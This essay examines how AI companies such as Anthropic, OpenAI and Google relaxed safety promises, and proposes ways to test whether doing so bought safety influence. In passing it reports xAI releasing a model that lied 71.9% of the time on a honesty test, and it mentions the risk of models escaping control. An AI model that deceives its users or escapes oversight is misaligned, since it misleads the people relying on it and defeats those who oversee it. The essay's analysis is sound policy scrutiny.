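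The wording is some evidence that OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic, since both clauses apply when a rival lacks comparable safeguards and both require the company to admit what it is doing. But their other conditions differ, and Google's text has no comparable conditions. METR had already recommended in 2023 that companies make an exception for when their rivals are careless, so all three could have taken the idea from METR.

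Outside events explain the timing at least as well. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish their policies by the Paris summit in February 2025, and Google published its revision a few days before the summit. A new US president had also just revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, so every American company faced less pressure from Washington at the same time.

Rules on military use changed in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military applications. OpenAI removed its ban in January 2024. Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November, and in the same week Anthropic announced a partnership with the defence contractor Palantir. Such arrangements take longer than a week to prepare, so neither company was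 reacting to the other's announcement, and both were probably seeking the same customer.

The changes sometimes started with companies less known for safety. Google separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry a year before Anthropic did, so if either copied the other, it was Anthropic.

There is a stronger case that OpenAI copied Anthropic's use of two documents. Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for legal compliance, which The Midas Project calls "significantly thinner" than the RSP. The group predicted that other companies would follow, and OpenAI published a separate compliance document in May 2026. But OpenAI also had a reason unrelated to Anthropic. In February critics had accused it of breaking its Preparedness Framework, and breaking a framework is more serious when the law requires the company to follow it.

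Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's February 2026 change as an excuse, but none is known to have cited it since. In August OpenAI slowed the development of Astra, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in the same month Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. So there is strong evidence that looser policies spread, but only weak evidence that one company's change caused the next. A company deciding whether to relax a promise should consider some risk of being copied, but should not be blamed for the whole trend.

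### Resignations and doubts

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024. Leike and Sutskever left in May. Daniel Kokotajlo also resigned that year because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, and in August he told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety had left. Miles Brundage left in October, and OpenAI disbanded his team, which had advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for AGI.

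Their reasons differed. Leike complained about computing power and the company's priorities, while Brundage wanted more freedom to publish. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic to work on alignment but said that OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. Leike's departure is the best evidence that a company can lose safety staff by breaking a promise, because he complained about computing power, which OpenAI had publicly promised his team. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI broke up another such group, its mission alignment team, in February 2026.

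There is less evidence from Anthropic, which did not lose a comparable group after it dropped its promise to pause. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned two weeks before that change. In a public letter, he described constant pressure to set aside what matters most, but he did not mention the policy.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention. In a post viewed more than 115 million times within days, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan quotes him describing Anthropic's staff as understanding the danger but "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would be as responsible.

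This directly attacks the frontier argument, but it isn't evidence that the February relaxation made Coxon leave. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he joined after the company dropped its promise. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He thought excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead, much as Zarkesh argued.

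Coxon's account is more credible because he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

The number of resignations greatly understates how worried the staff are. Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with parts of his post and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed July's open letter on slowing AI development.

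In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who knew of the debates inside the two companies and said that, by November, many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or thought they were out of touch with the danger.

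More than two dozen people is a lot for a news report, but they are a tiny share of the staff, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than most. Both companies partly accepted the concern in their replies to Mills. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Six days later, Amodei announced the pause in releases.

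If Anthropic's staff helped bring that about, they partly replaced the promise the company had dropped. But employees can do this only while they know about the danger and are willing to speak, whereas a written promise was supposed to work even if employees stayed silent.

### What outside audits measure

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Sixteen companies had signed by summer 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 items (30 for each company), agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

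The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with four. Companies founded over concern about AI risk did much better than average but only slightly better than Microsoft. A difference of one or two points means little because the scorers initially disagreed about seven items for a typical company.

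Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero. Anthropic was the only company whose documents mentioned a programme against insider threats. It would presumably have kept that point after narrowing its protection against insiders in May 2025, since the criterion was whether such a programme existed.

The main weakness of the method is that Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, so press accounts didn't count. OpenAI ranked first even though, according to those accounts, it refused its superalignment team the chips it had promised during the period the study covers. Wang and colleagues didn't give OpenAI the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, but they didn't give it to 13 other companies either.

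The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index draws on sources including press reports, outside tests and a survey of the companies. For the latest edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and their own judgement of which mattered most. The table gives five companies' overall scores from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the latest edition. A score of 4 is an A, 3 a B and 2 a C. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* gives the first edition's letter grades.

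| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | D- | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

Anthropic has led every edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, but it has never scored above a C+. Its overall score barely changed after it dropped its promise to pause. Its grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, although the reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and the institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change. OpenAI and Google also scored higher in July 2025 than in December 2024, although both had loosened their frameworks in between.

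The framework grade may have improved because Anthropic added Risk Reports and outside reviews when it dropped the promise, and reviewers judged the new policy better overall, as Williams and Freund more or less did. Reviewers may also have simply rewarded detail. The panel lost two members and gained one, which could by itself explain a small rise. The two indicators added since the previous edition could not explain the rise, because they belong to a different area.

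The Institute is not neutral, since it campaigns against building superintelligence. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on building superintelligence until it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. Neither indicator can change the total much, and any bias from its campaigning would hardly explain why Anthropic's framework grade rose.

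The more serious problem is that outsiders lack information. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume official reports are truthful and can't judge how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Neither audit could measure a promise's effect on a decision the company never had to make. The evidence for the latest edition ended in early June 2026. Anthropic had not yet paused under its old policy, so a reviewer looking for changed behaviour at that point would have found almost none. The dangerous models and the pauses came later that summer and autumn.

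Tracking individual promises reveals some of what the scores leave out. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not fully met them. Meta, xAI and Mistral were among those that fell short. The group has since followed particular cases on a public tracker called Watchtower.

In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google at first said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing safety evaluations applied. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High capability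 in cybersecurity, without all the protections against misalignment that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that those protections applied only to models that could also act alone over long periods.

The Midas Project looks for broken promises and doesn't count kept ones, so we can't tell from these cases how often companies break promises. But they show that a company can abandon a promise without changing its written policy, so an outsider who compared only policy texts would have missed all three cases.

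### What a promise is now worth

These cases support the best defence of Anthropic's revision, which is that a company does less harm by openly withdrawing a promise it won't keep than by leaving it in place. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke important promises, but he thanked the company for saying so in advance and wrote that breaking them officially shows more integrity than "silently breaking them later". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's sharper critics, called the old policy obviously unworkable. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should never have published the policy and should still answer for publishing it.

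The defence is persuasive when the alternative is what xAI did. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and then argued that a dangerous model fell outside it, outsiders would have lost the promise anyway, along with their reason to believe the company's test results. Karnofsky's worry that the old policy rewarded people for not finding danger also supports the defence. But the comparison leaves out the option of honouring the promise. And if a company may honourably withdraw any promise as soon as it expects to break it, outsiders can learn from its promises only what it currently intends.

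David Dalrymple, a safety researcher outside Anthropic who writes as davidad, defended the revision on different grounds. He argued that voluntary promises to slow down were useful in 2024, when they might have led to an agreement among many parties, but that such an agreement was no longer plausible. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed and said the company had misjudged how favourable the politics would be. Habryka answered that a company can't find out which firm commitments work best by trying several, because a commitment made as an experiment isn't firm. Dalrymple's forecast also looks too pessimistic now, since by the autumn Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down and OpenAI was proposing common limits.

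The damage is easiest to see among people who follow the companies closely. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic plainly hadn't read the policy. After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions, and that these could still change. That distinction is defensible, but a reader who accepts it will take the next clearly stated commitment less seriously.

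Ruben Bloom, another LessWrong regular, described the same loss happening twice. In 2022, he says, Anthropic employees told him to worry less because the company would not push the frontier. When that assurance lapsed, the RSP became the reason not to worry, and then Anthropic withdrew its central promise. Someone with this experience will probably discount a third assurance, even if it is sincere.

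The Safety Index's expert panel was just as harsh, saying that the weakened pledges had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes too far, because within five months OpenAI had slowed Astra and Anthropic had paused its releases.

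Companies and evaluators still kept working with Anthropic. METR sent a team into Anthropic's offices, OpenAI responded to Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with a similar offer, and five other companies signed the White House accord alongside Anthropic. So the loss of trust has not stopped others from cooperating when they can check what Anthropic does, or when they risk little by joining. It would matter more for a conditional pause, because a rival would have to give up something valuable on the belief that Anthropic will stay paused.

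There is now some evidence on whether Anthropic can win back some trust. When the company dropped its promise, Mowshowitz expected it to use its rivals' carelessness as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the danger. He pledged to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious sacrifice to itself. The pause that began on 30 November is the first that might meet those conditions.

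## What evidence would show that the trade bought safety influence

A company that relaxes a safety promise in order to protect its influence accepts some extra danger now in return for good it expects to do later. Outsiders could judge this trade much better if the company wrote down its expectations before it knew the result. In February 2026 Anthropic listed what it had hoped its scaling policy would achieve and said which hopes had come true. But it published the hopes and the verdicts together, and called the list "a rough description", so readers can't tell how much influence Anthropic would have counted as success in 2023.

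### A test for each premise

The five premises of the frontier argument can fail separately, so each needs its own test.

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keeping the promise would cost the company its place | A company that keeps a similar promise drops out of the leading group and stays out | It keeps the promise and stays, or soon returns | Independent model testers; the company's sales and computing records |
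| 2. That place brings influence the company could not get elsewhere | Rivals or officials act on its example after ignoring the same request from outsiders | People without frontier models win the same changes | Rivals' staff, officials, outside evaluators |
| 3. The company will use the influence for safety | It supports rules that would also bind itself, or spends part of its lead on safety | It lobbies for weaker rules, or gives its safety teams less than it promised | Legislators' files, lobbying records, internal budgets |
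| 4. The gain exceeds the harm | Rivals' safeguards improve by more than the company's own weaken | Rivals speed up or copy the relaxation | Government testers, embedded evaluators, incident reports |
| 5. No cheaper way would keep the influence | The company tried a smaller concession and it failed | The company never tried an obvious smaller concession | Board papers, trustees, former staff |

Premise 1 needs a definition of the frontier. For instance, a company could count as at the frontier if its best model is no more than four months behind the leader's on independent tests. The exact number matters less than choosing it in advance, because someone who chooses it afterwards can pick one that the company just meets or just misses.

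OpenAI's pauses in 2026 could have provided good data on this premise. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, OpenAI later said that its pause in training and evaluation had set it back competitively. That is probably true, but it could mean losing a week or losing half its lead. An estimate of the setback in weeks, checked by an evaluator with access to the training records, would be much more useful.

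Premise 3 can be judged by a company's own reasoning. Williams and Freund argued that if Anthropic believes the underlying problem is collective action, it should by its own logic push harder for regulation, and they thought its efforts fell short of that. A researcher could check this by comparing the bills a company supports with the safeguards it says the whole industry needs.

Premise 4 is the hardest to test, because it requires measuring the gain and the harm on the same scale. One partial measure is how long skilled testers need to get past each company's safeguards. Suppose this time falls from 40 hours to 30 at the company after it relaxes a commitment, but rises from 5 to 20 at its weakest rival. Someone looking for help with a weapon will choose the model whose safeguards are easiest to get past, so the world is probably safer, provided the company's influence caused the rival's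 improvement. But this measure doesn't capture the risk of a model escaping control, which can happen at the company with the strongest safeguards as well as the one with the weakest.

### Comparing companies that changed with companies that did not

A study of the chemical industry is a useful model for testing what a voluntary safety policy achieves. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that all members had to adopt. The codes specified procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution, and companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for failing.

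King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme's members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some are far more poisonous than others. Since large plants emit more than small ones, they also calculated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure, combined the scores for each firm, and measured how each firm's score changed from year to year.

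Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because this method relies on firms that joined or left, and few did after 1990. The study is therefore weak evidence that the programme slowed members' improvement, but better evidence that it did not speed it up. Firms that polluted more than their peers had also been more likely to join, perhaps because membership gave them some protection from scrutiny.

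The comparison over time is even more relevant to AI. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, and its toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period studied. Responsible Care members improved no faster than before, so the acceleration came from non-members. Someone who looked only at the industry total might have credited the programme. King and Lenox suggest that it may have led non-members to improve by drawing public attention to them.

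The same design, called difference-in-differences, could test premise 1. Suppose a company relaxes a promise and its lag behind the leader falls from three months to one, while the average lag of similar companies that kept their promises falls from four months to three. The company gained two months, but it would probably have gained one of them anyway, so the estimated effect of the relaxation is one month.

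Researchers would struggle to compare AI companies that relaxed their safety commitments with ones that didn't, because there are very few companies and most of the leading ones have relaxed something. The companies also influence each other. If Anthropic's relaxation lets it improve OpenAI's behaviour, as the frontier argument predicts, then OpenAI's behaviour can't show what would have happened without the relaxation. This kind of comparison is therefore better for studying changes within a company than its influence on others.

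Researchers could avoid the first problem by comparing promises within one company. In 2026, Anthropic kept its protections against amateur weapon-makers but stopped promising security against state-backed thieves. If work on security against state-backed thieves slowed while work on the weapon protections continued, the relaxation would be a likely cause. If both slowed, the cause was probably something else, such as a rush to release a model. Researchers could also rescore the questions that Wang and colleagues used every six months, though the answers for any one company tend to change together.

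Researchers should test how well safeguards work in addition to counting policies. King and Lenox point out that pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation, so a trade association can help its members by improving public opinion without reducing pollution. If researchers only count policies, an AI company has a similar temptation to improve its reputation without improving its safeguards.

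Publishing an unflattering result can also do some good. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a reply to the study, which said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that King later cited a federal report crediting the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. King has an interest in making that claim, but the changes match the weaknesses the study identified.

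### Timing rivals' responses

Financial economists use event studies to measure how news affects a share price, comparing the price after the news with what it would normally have been. Researchers could study safety practices the same way, by comparing how quickly each rival adopts a practice after one company does with how quickly rivals adopt similar practices that no competitor has just introduced.

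Whether rivals' adoption of a safety practice is evidence of influence depends heavily on how often they would have adopted it anyway. Suppose each company has a 5% chance each month of adopting a practice, whatever its rivals do. The chance that a given rival adopts it within six months is then about 26%, and the chance that at least one of four rivals does is about 71%. One follower within six months is therefore very weak evidence of influence. Three followers out of four would be hard to explain as coincidence, though a new law or a shared scare could also have pushed them all to act.

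A good test would be whether other companies copy Anthropic's Risk Reports. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky hoped that other companies would publish similar reports and roadmaps, and expected that they would then feel pressure to make them good, because outsiders could compare them. But Williams and Freund note that the contents look broadly like what companies are already expected to tell regulators under California's law and the European code. If a rival starts publishing such reports, the law may be the reason. Better evidence would be a rival copying something the law doesn't require, such as letting outside reviewers publish their opinion of the company's redactions.

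Researchers should also record how much of a practice each rival adopts. For embedded evaluators, they could date OpenAI's pledge, the announcement of its partners and the first critical finding that a partner publishes. If they counted the pledge alone, they would record a success in September 2026, before they could tell whether the partners would publish critical findings. They should also check whether each rival was already working on the practice when the first company announced it.

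### Tracing a decision from the inside

Process tracing means looking for the evidence that each step in a supposed chain of causes would have left. For the frontier argument, the steps might be that a company relaxes a promise, stays at the frontier as a result, and adopts a safety practice that a rival's managers notice, discuss and copy. The explanation fails if the rival's managers approved the practice before they heard of the company's example, even if the rival announced it after the company did.

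Internal documents are the best source, especially ones written before anybody had a reason to claim credit. Rivals presumably record why candidates turn them down, and their managers may have discussed those records before changing a policy. A researcher with access to the records and the discussions could quickly check Amodei's claim that good practices spread through recruits, while outsiders have to guess from press reports.

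Drafts of a bill are especially useful evidence of influence on legislation. If a phrase appears in a company's letter in July and in the amended bill in August, the company probably had some influence, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. The researcher then has to judge whether the change made the bill stronger and whether other groups had asked for the same thing.

Process tracing can also reveal why a company relaxed a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the new approach to a "collective action problem". Karnofsky wrote that for him the change was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws. The two accounts are compatible, since he also opposed pausing unilaterally. But if the drafts from 2025 are mostly about flawed incentives and the argument about competitors appears only near the end, then that argument did more to justify the change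 than to cause it.

Interviews can fill gaps in the documents, but people forget, and they tend to remember their own employer as braver than it was. Admissions against the speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight. For example, a statement that OpenAI copied Anthropic would be stronger evidence coming from OpenAI, which has little to gain by saying so, than from Anthropic.

### How much each piece of evidence should count

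Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these kinds of evidence. Start with the odds that the company influenced its rival. For each new piece of evidence, multiply the odds by how likely that evidence would be if there was influence, divided by how likely it would be if there was none:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if influence) / P(evidence if no influence)

Suppose the odds that the company influenced a rival start out even, and the rival adopts the practice within six months. If the chance of that is 0.8 with influence and 0.4 without, the adoption doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Then a document turns up in which the rival names the company's example as the cause. Few companies write such things down, so the chance of finding one is only 0.3 even if there was influence, and 0.03 if there was none. The document multiplies the odds by ten, to 20 to 1, and the probability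 rises to 95%.

These numbers are illustrative. The calculation also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether there was influence, the speed of adoption doesn't help us predict whether such a document exists. Evidence that shares a source breaks this assumption, so two newspaper stories about the same memo should count as one piece of evidence.

The document is much stronger evidence than the quick adoption, even though it was less likely to turn up whether or not the trade bought influence. The strength of evidence depends on how many times more likely it is if the trade bought influence than if it didn't. For the same reason, failing to find a document is only weak evidence against influence. With these numbers, a thorough search that finds nothing lowers the probability of influence from 67% to 59%.

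A company's own statement that it influenced a rival is very weak evidence that it did. If the company would make this claim with 95% probability when it is true and 80% when it is false, the claim raises a 50% probability of influence only to 54%. A false claim can be sincere, because the company can mistake a coincidence for its own influence.

A person's starting estimate matters less as strong evidence accumulates. A sceptic who is initially 20% sure that the company influenced its rival would be 83% sure after learning of the quick adoption and the document. But this evidence doesn't show whether the company needed to relax its commitments to have that influence. If there is a 30% chance that it did, even someone who is 95% sure of the influence should put the chance that the relaxation led to it at about 29%.

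### What a company could publish

Most of this evidence would be easier to collect if companies prepared for it. Suppose a company wants to drop a promise to give outside testers eight weeks with every new model before release. It could publish something like the following on the day it makes the change.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| The expected loss from keeping the promise | If the company keeps the eight-week wait, a 50% chance of being more than four months behind the leader a year from now; if it drops the wait, 20% |
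| The influence it expects, and by when | A 60% chance that two of four named rivals will let outside testers publish their findings by the end of 2027; if it keeps the wait, 40% |
| How it will use its position | Support a law that imposes the eight-week wait on every frontier company, and delay its next model by a month if testers find a serious fault |
| An outside judge | A named group with access to the company's sales and training records publishes a verdict by 31 January 2028 |
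| A condition for restoring the promise or stopping | If fewer than two rivals follow, the wait applies again to every model from March 2028 |

The company makes each forecast twice, with and without the relaxation, because the difference is the effect it expects the relaxation to have. In this example, it expects the relaxation to raise its chance of staying at the frontier by 30 percentage points, but its chance of influencing two rivals by only 20, from 40% to 60%. If both rivals do follow, the company's own forecasts imply about a one-in-three chance (0.2/0.6) that they would not have done so without the relaxation, assuming that it would not have discouraged either rival from following.

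A single outcome can't show whether a 60% forecast was right. But companies relax promises often enough to build a record, and a company that repeatedly forecasts influence it doesn't gain should lose the benefit of the doubt.

Forecasts also need exact terms. In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally slow its development "by a significant amount" because of a policy like the RSP. Six months later OpenAI slowed Astra, as its framework required. Whether that refutes him depends on what counts as significant. A forecast that measured the slowdown in weeks would have avoided the argument.

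Existing policies contain parts of this list. If Anthropic relies heavily on the danger from rivals to justify going ahead, it must describe the benefits of staying at the frontier in its Risk Report. In each report, it must also review past changes to safeguards and goals it missed, but it doesn't have to check whether the benefits claimed in an earlier report occurred. About once a year, a third party will review whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but the review excludes "substantive outcomes". Anthropic could set a date for each expected benefit and ask the same reviewer to check whether it had occurred by then.

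OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but only for the kind of danger concerned, and only if it announces the change and provides some evidence. The framework doesn't cover what happens if the rival later improves. OpenAI could promise to restore its own safeguards within, say, 30 days of confirming that the rival's are comparable.

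### Secrecy, competition law and gaming

Only the judge needs to see these disclosures in full. A company could reasonably object to sharing them more widely, because rivals could learn about its plans from a forecast that it will be four months behind, and a listed company has to be careful about predicting lost sales. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors already provide for a secure workspace on its premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and a way to settle disputes. A company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its forecast, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text, and release the forecast a year later. Rivals would learn little of use, and the company could not change its predictions without being detected.

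King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts the penalties an industry can impose on members who break a joint agreement, which is one reason the chemical association relied on gentle pressure. A company can publish a forecast or relax its own promise without its rivals' agreement. The condition for restoring the promise is legally riskier, because announcing that a company will hold back if its rivals do could look like an invitation to restrict output. It would be safer to tie the condition to the judge's findings, or to give the forecast to a regulator.

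The nuclear industry shows how a government regulator can back up self-regulation. Its association of power companies inspects its own members and has twice shared its assessment of a member with the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. AI still has few such outsiders. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could help by committing to work with organisations of this kind, which would give people a reason to found them.

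The most serious objection is that a company could game the process by forecasting influence that it knows a rival is about to grant anyway, or by choosing a friendly judge. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the general hazards, including adverse selection, in which the worst performers are keenest to join a scheme that makes them look good, and moral hazard, in which members slack off after joining. A detailed forecast could similarly make a careless AI company look responsible.

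Someone other than management could choose the judge. At Anthropic, this could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already approves the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. The judge could set the normal rate of adoption, so that the company gets no credit for changes that would have happened anyway. The judge should also decide whether the condition for restoring the promise has been met.

Karnofsky also warns that people who think a requirement is unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose, which is a reason to keep the list short. A company would have to complete the list only when it weakened a promise, and it has presumably already thought about most of the answers. A company that can't say what influence it expects is probably not relying on the frontier argument.

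### Three relaxations scored

The table applies the tests to the three relaxations for which companies most clearly cited competition. "Supported" and "contradicted" mean that the public evidence leans that way, and "untested" means that the evidence is insufficient to judge.

| Premise | Anthropic drops its promise to pause (RSP 3.0) | OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals | Google drops its weapons pledge |
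|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Keeping the promise would cost the company its place | Untested | Untested | Contradicted |
| 2. That place brings influence the company could not get elsewhere | Supported, mainly by one case | Untested | Untested |
| 3. The company will use the influence for safety | Supported in part | Untested | Untested |
| 4. The gain exceeds the harm | Untested | Untested | Untested |
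| 5. No cheaper way would keep the influence | Contradicted | Untested | Contradicted |

Google has the weakest case. It kept the pledge for more than six years and was still one of the leading companies when it dropped it, and the military work it had given up was tiny compared with its revenue. It could also have added a narrow exception for, say, missile defence instead of dropping the pledge. Google named no influence over safety that it expected to gain. It could still produce some evidence for premise 2 by showing that it had won safety terms in a weapons contract that another supplier would not have asked for, such as a stronger requirement for human control. The Pentagon and the congressional committees that oversee it could confirm this.

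OpenAI apparently hasn't used its clause, so the clause's effects remain untested. It was still available in May 2026, when OpenAI continued to call the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company then slowed Astra without invoking the clause and stayed among the leaders, which is slight evidence that it doesn't need one. If OpenAI invokes the clause, researchers will be able to measure changes in its safeguards and its rivals' from the exact date of the announcement. Changes in its influence will be harder to assess, because the clause doesn't require OpenAI to predict any.

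In Anthropic's case, the main evidence for premise 2 is OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators. The evidence for premise 3 is mixed. Anthropic let the evaluators in and later gave up part of its lead to pause, but it also circulated a bill weaker than one already before Congress.

Premise 5 fails because Anthropic could have kept its promise and used the exit clause if necessary. Karnofsky gives two further reasons against doing so. Staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans, and if Anthropic had invoked the clause and nobody had been alarmed, other companies would have learned that they could scrap a promise once it became inconvenient. These are sensible reasons to drop the promise outright, but neither is a reason to think that Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier by waiting, as the premise requires.

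The mark for Premise 1 is the most likely to change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeated in July that the situation the company feared "has not yet arisen". That may have changed in the autumn, when, by Anthropic's account, its models reached the point at which the old policy would have required much stronger security. Nobody outside the company has assessed whether it could have built that security in time, or how far it would have fallen behind while doing so. METR already has a team in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic could ask that team to assess both questions.
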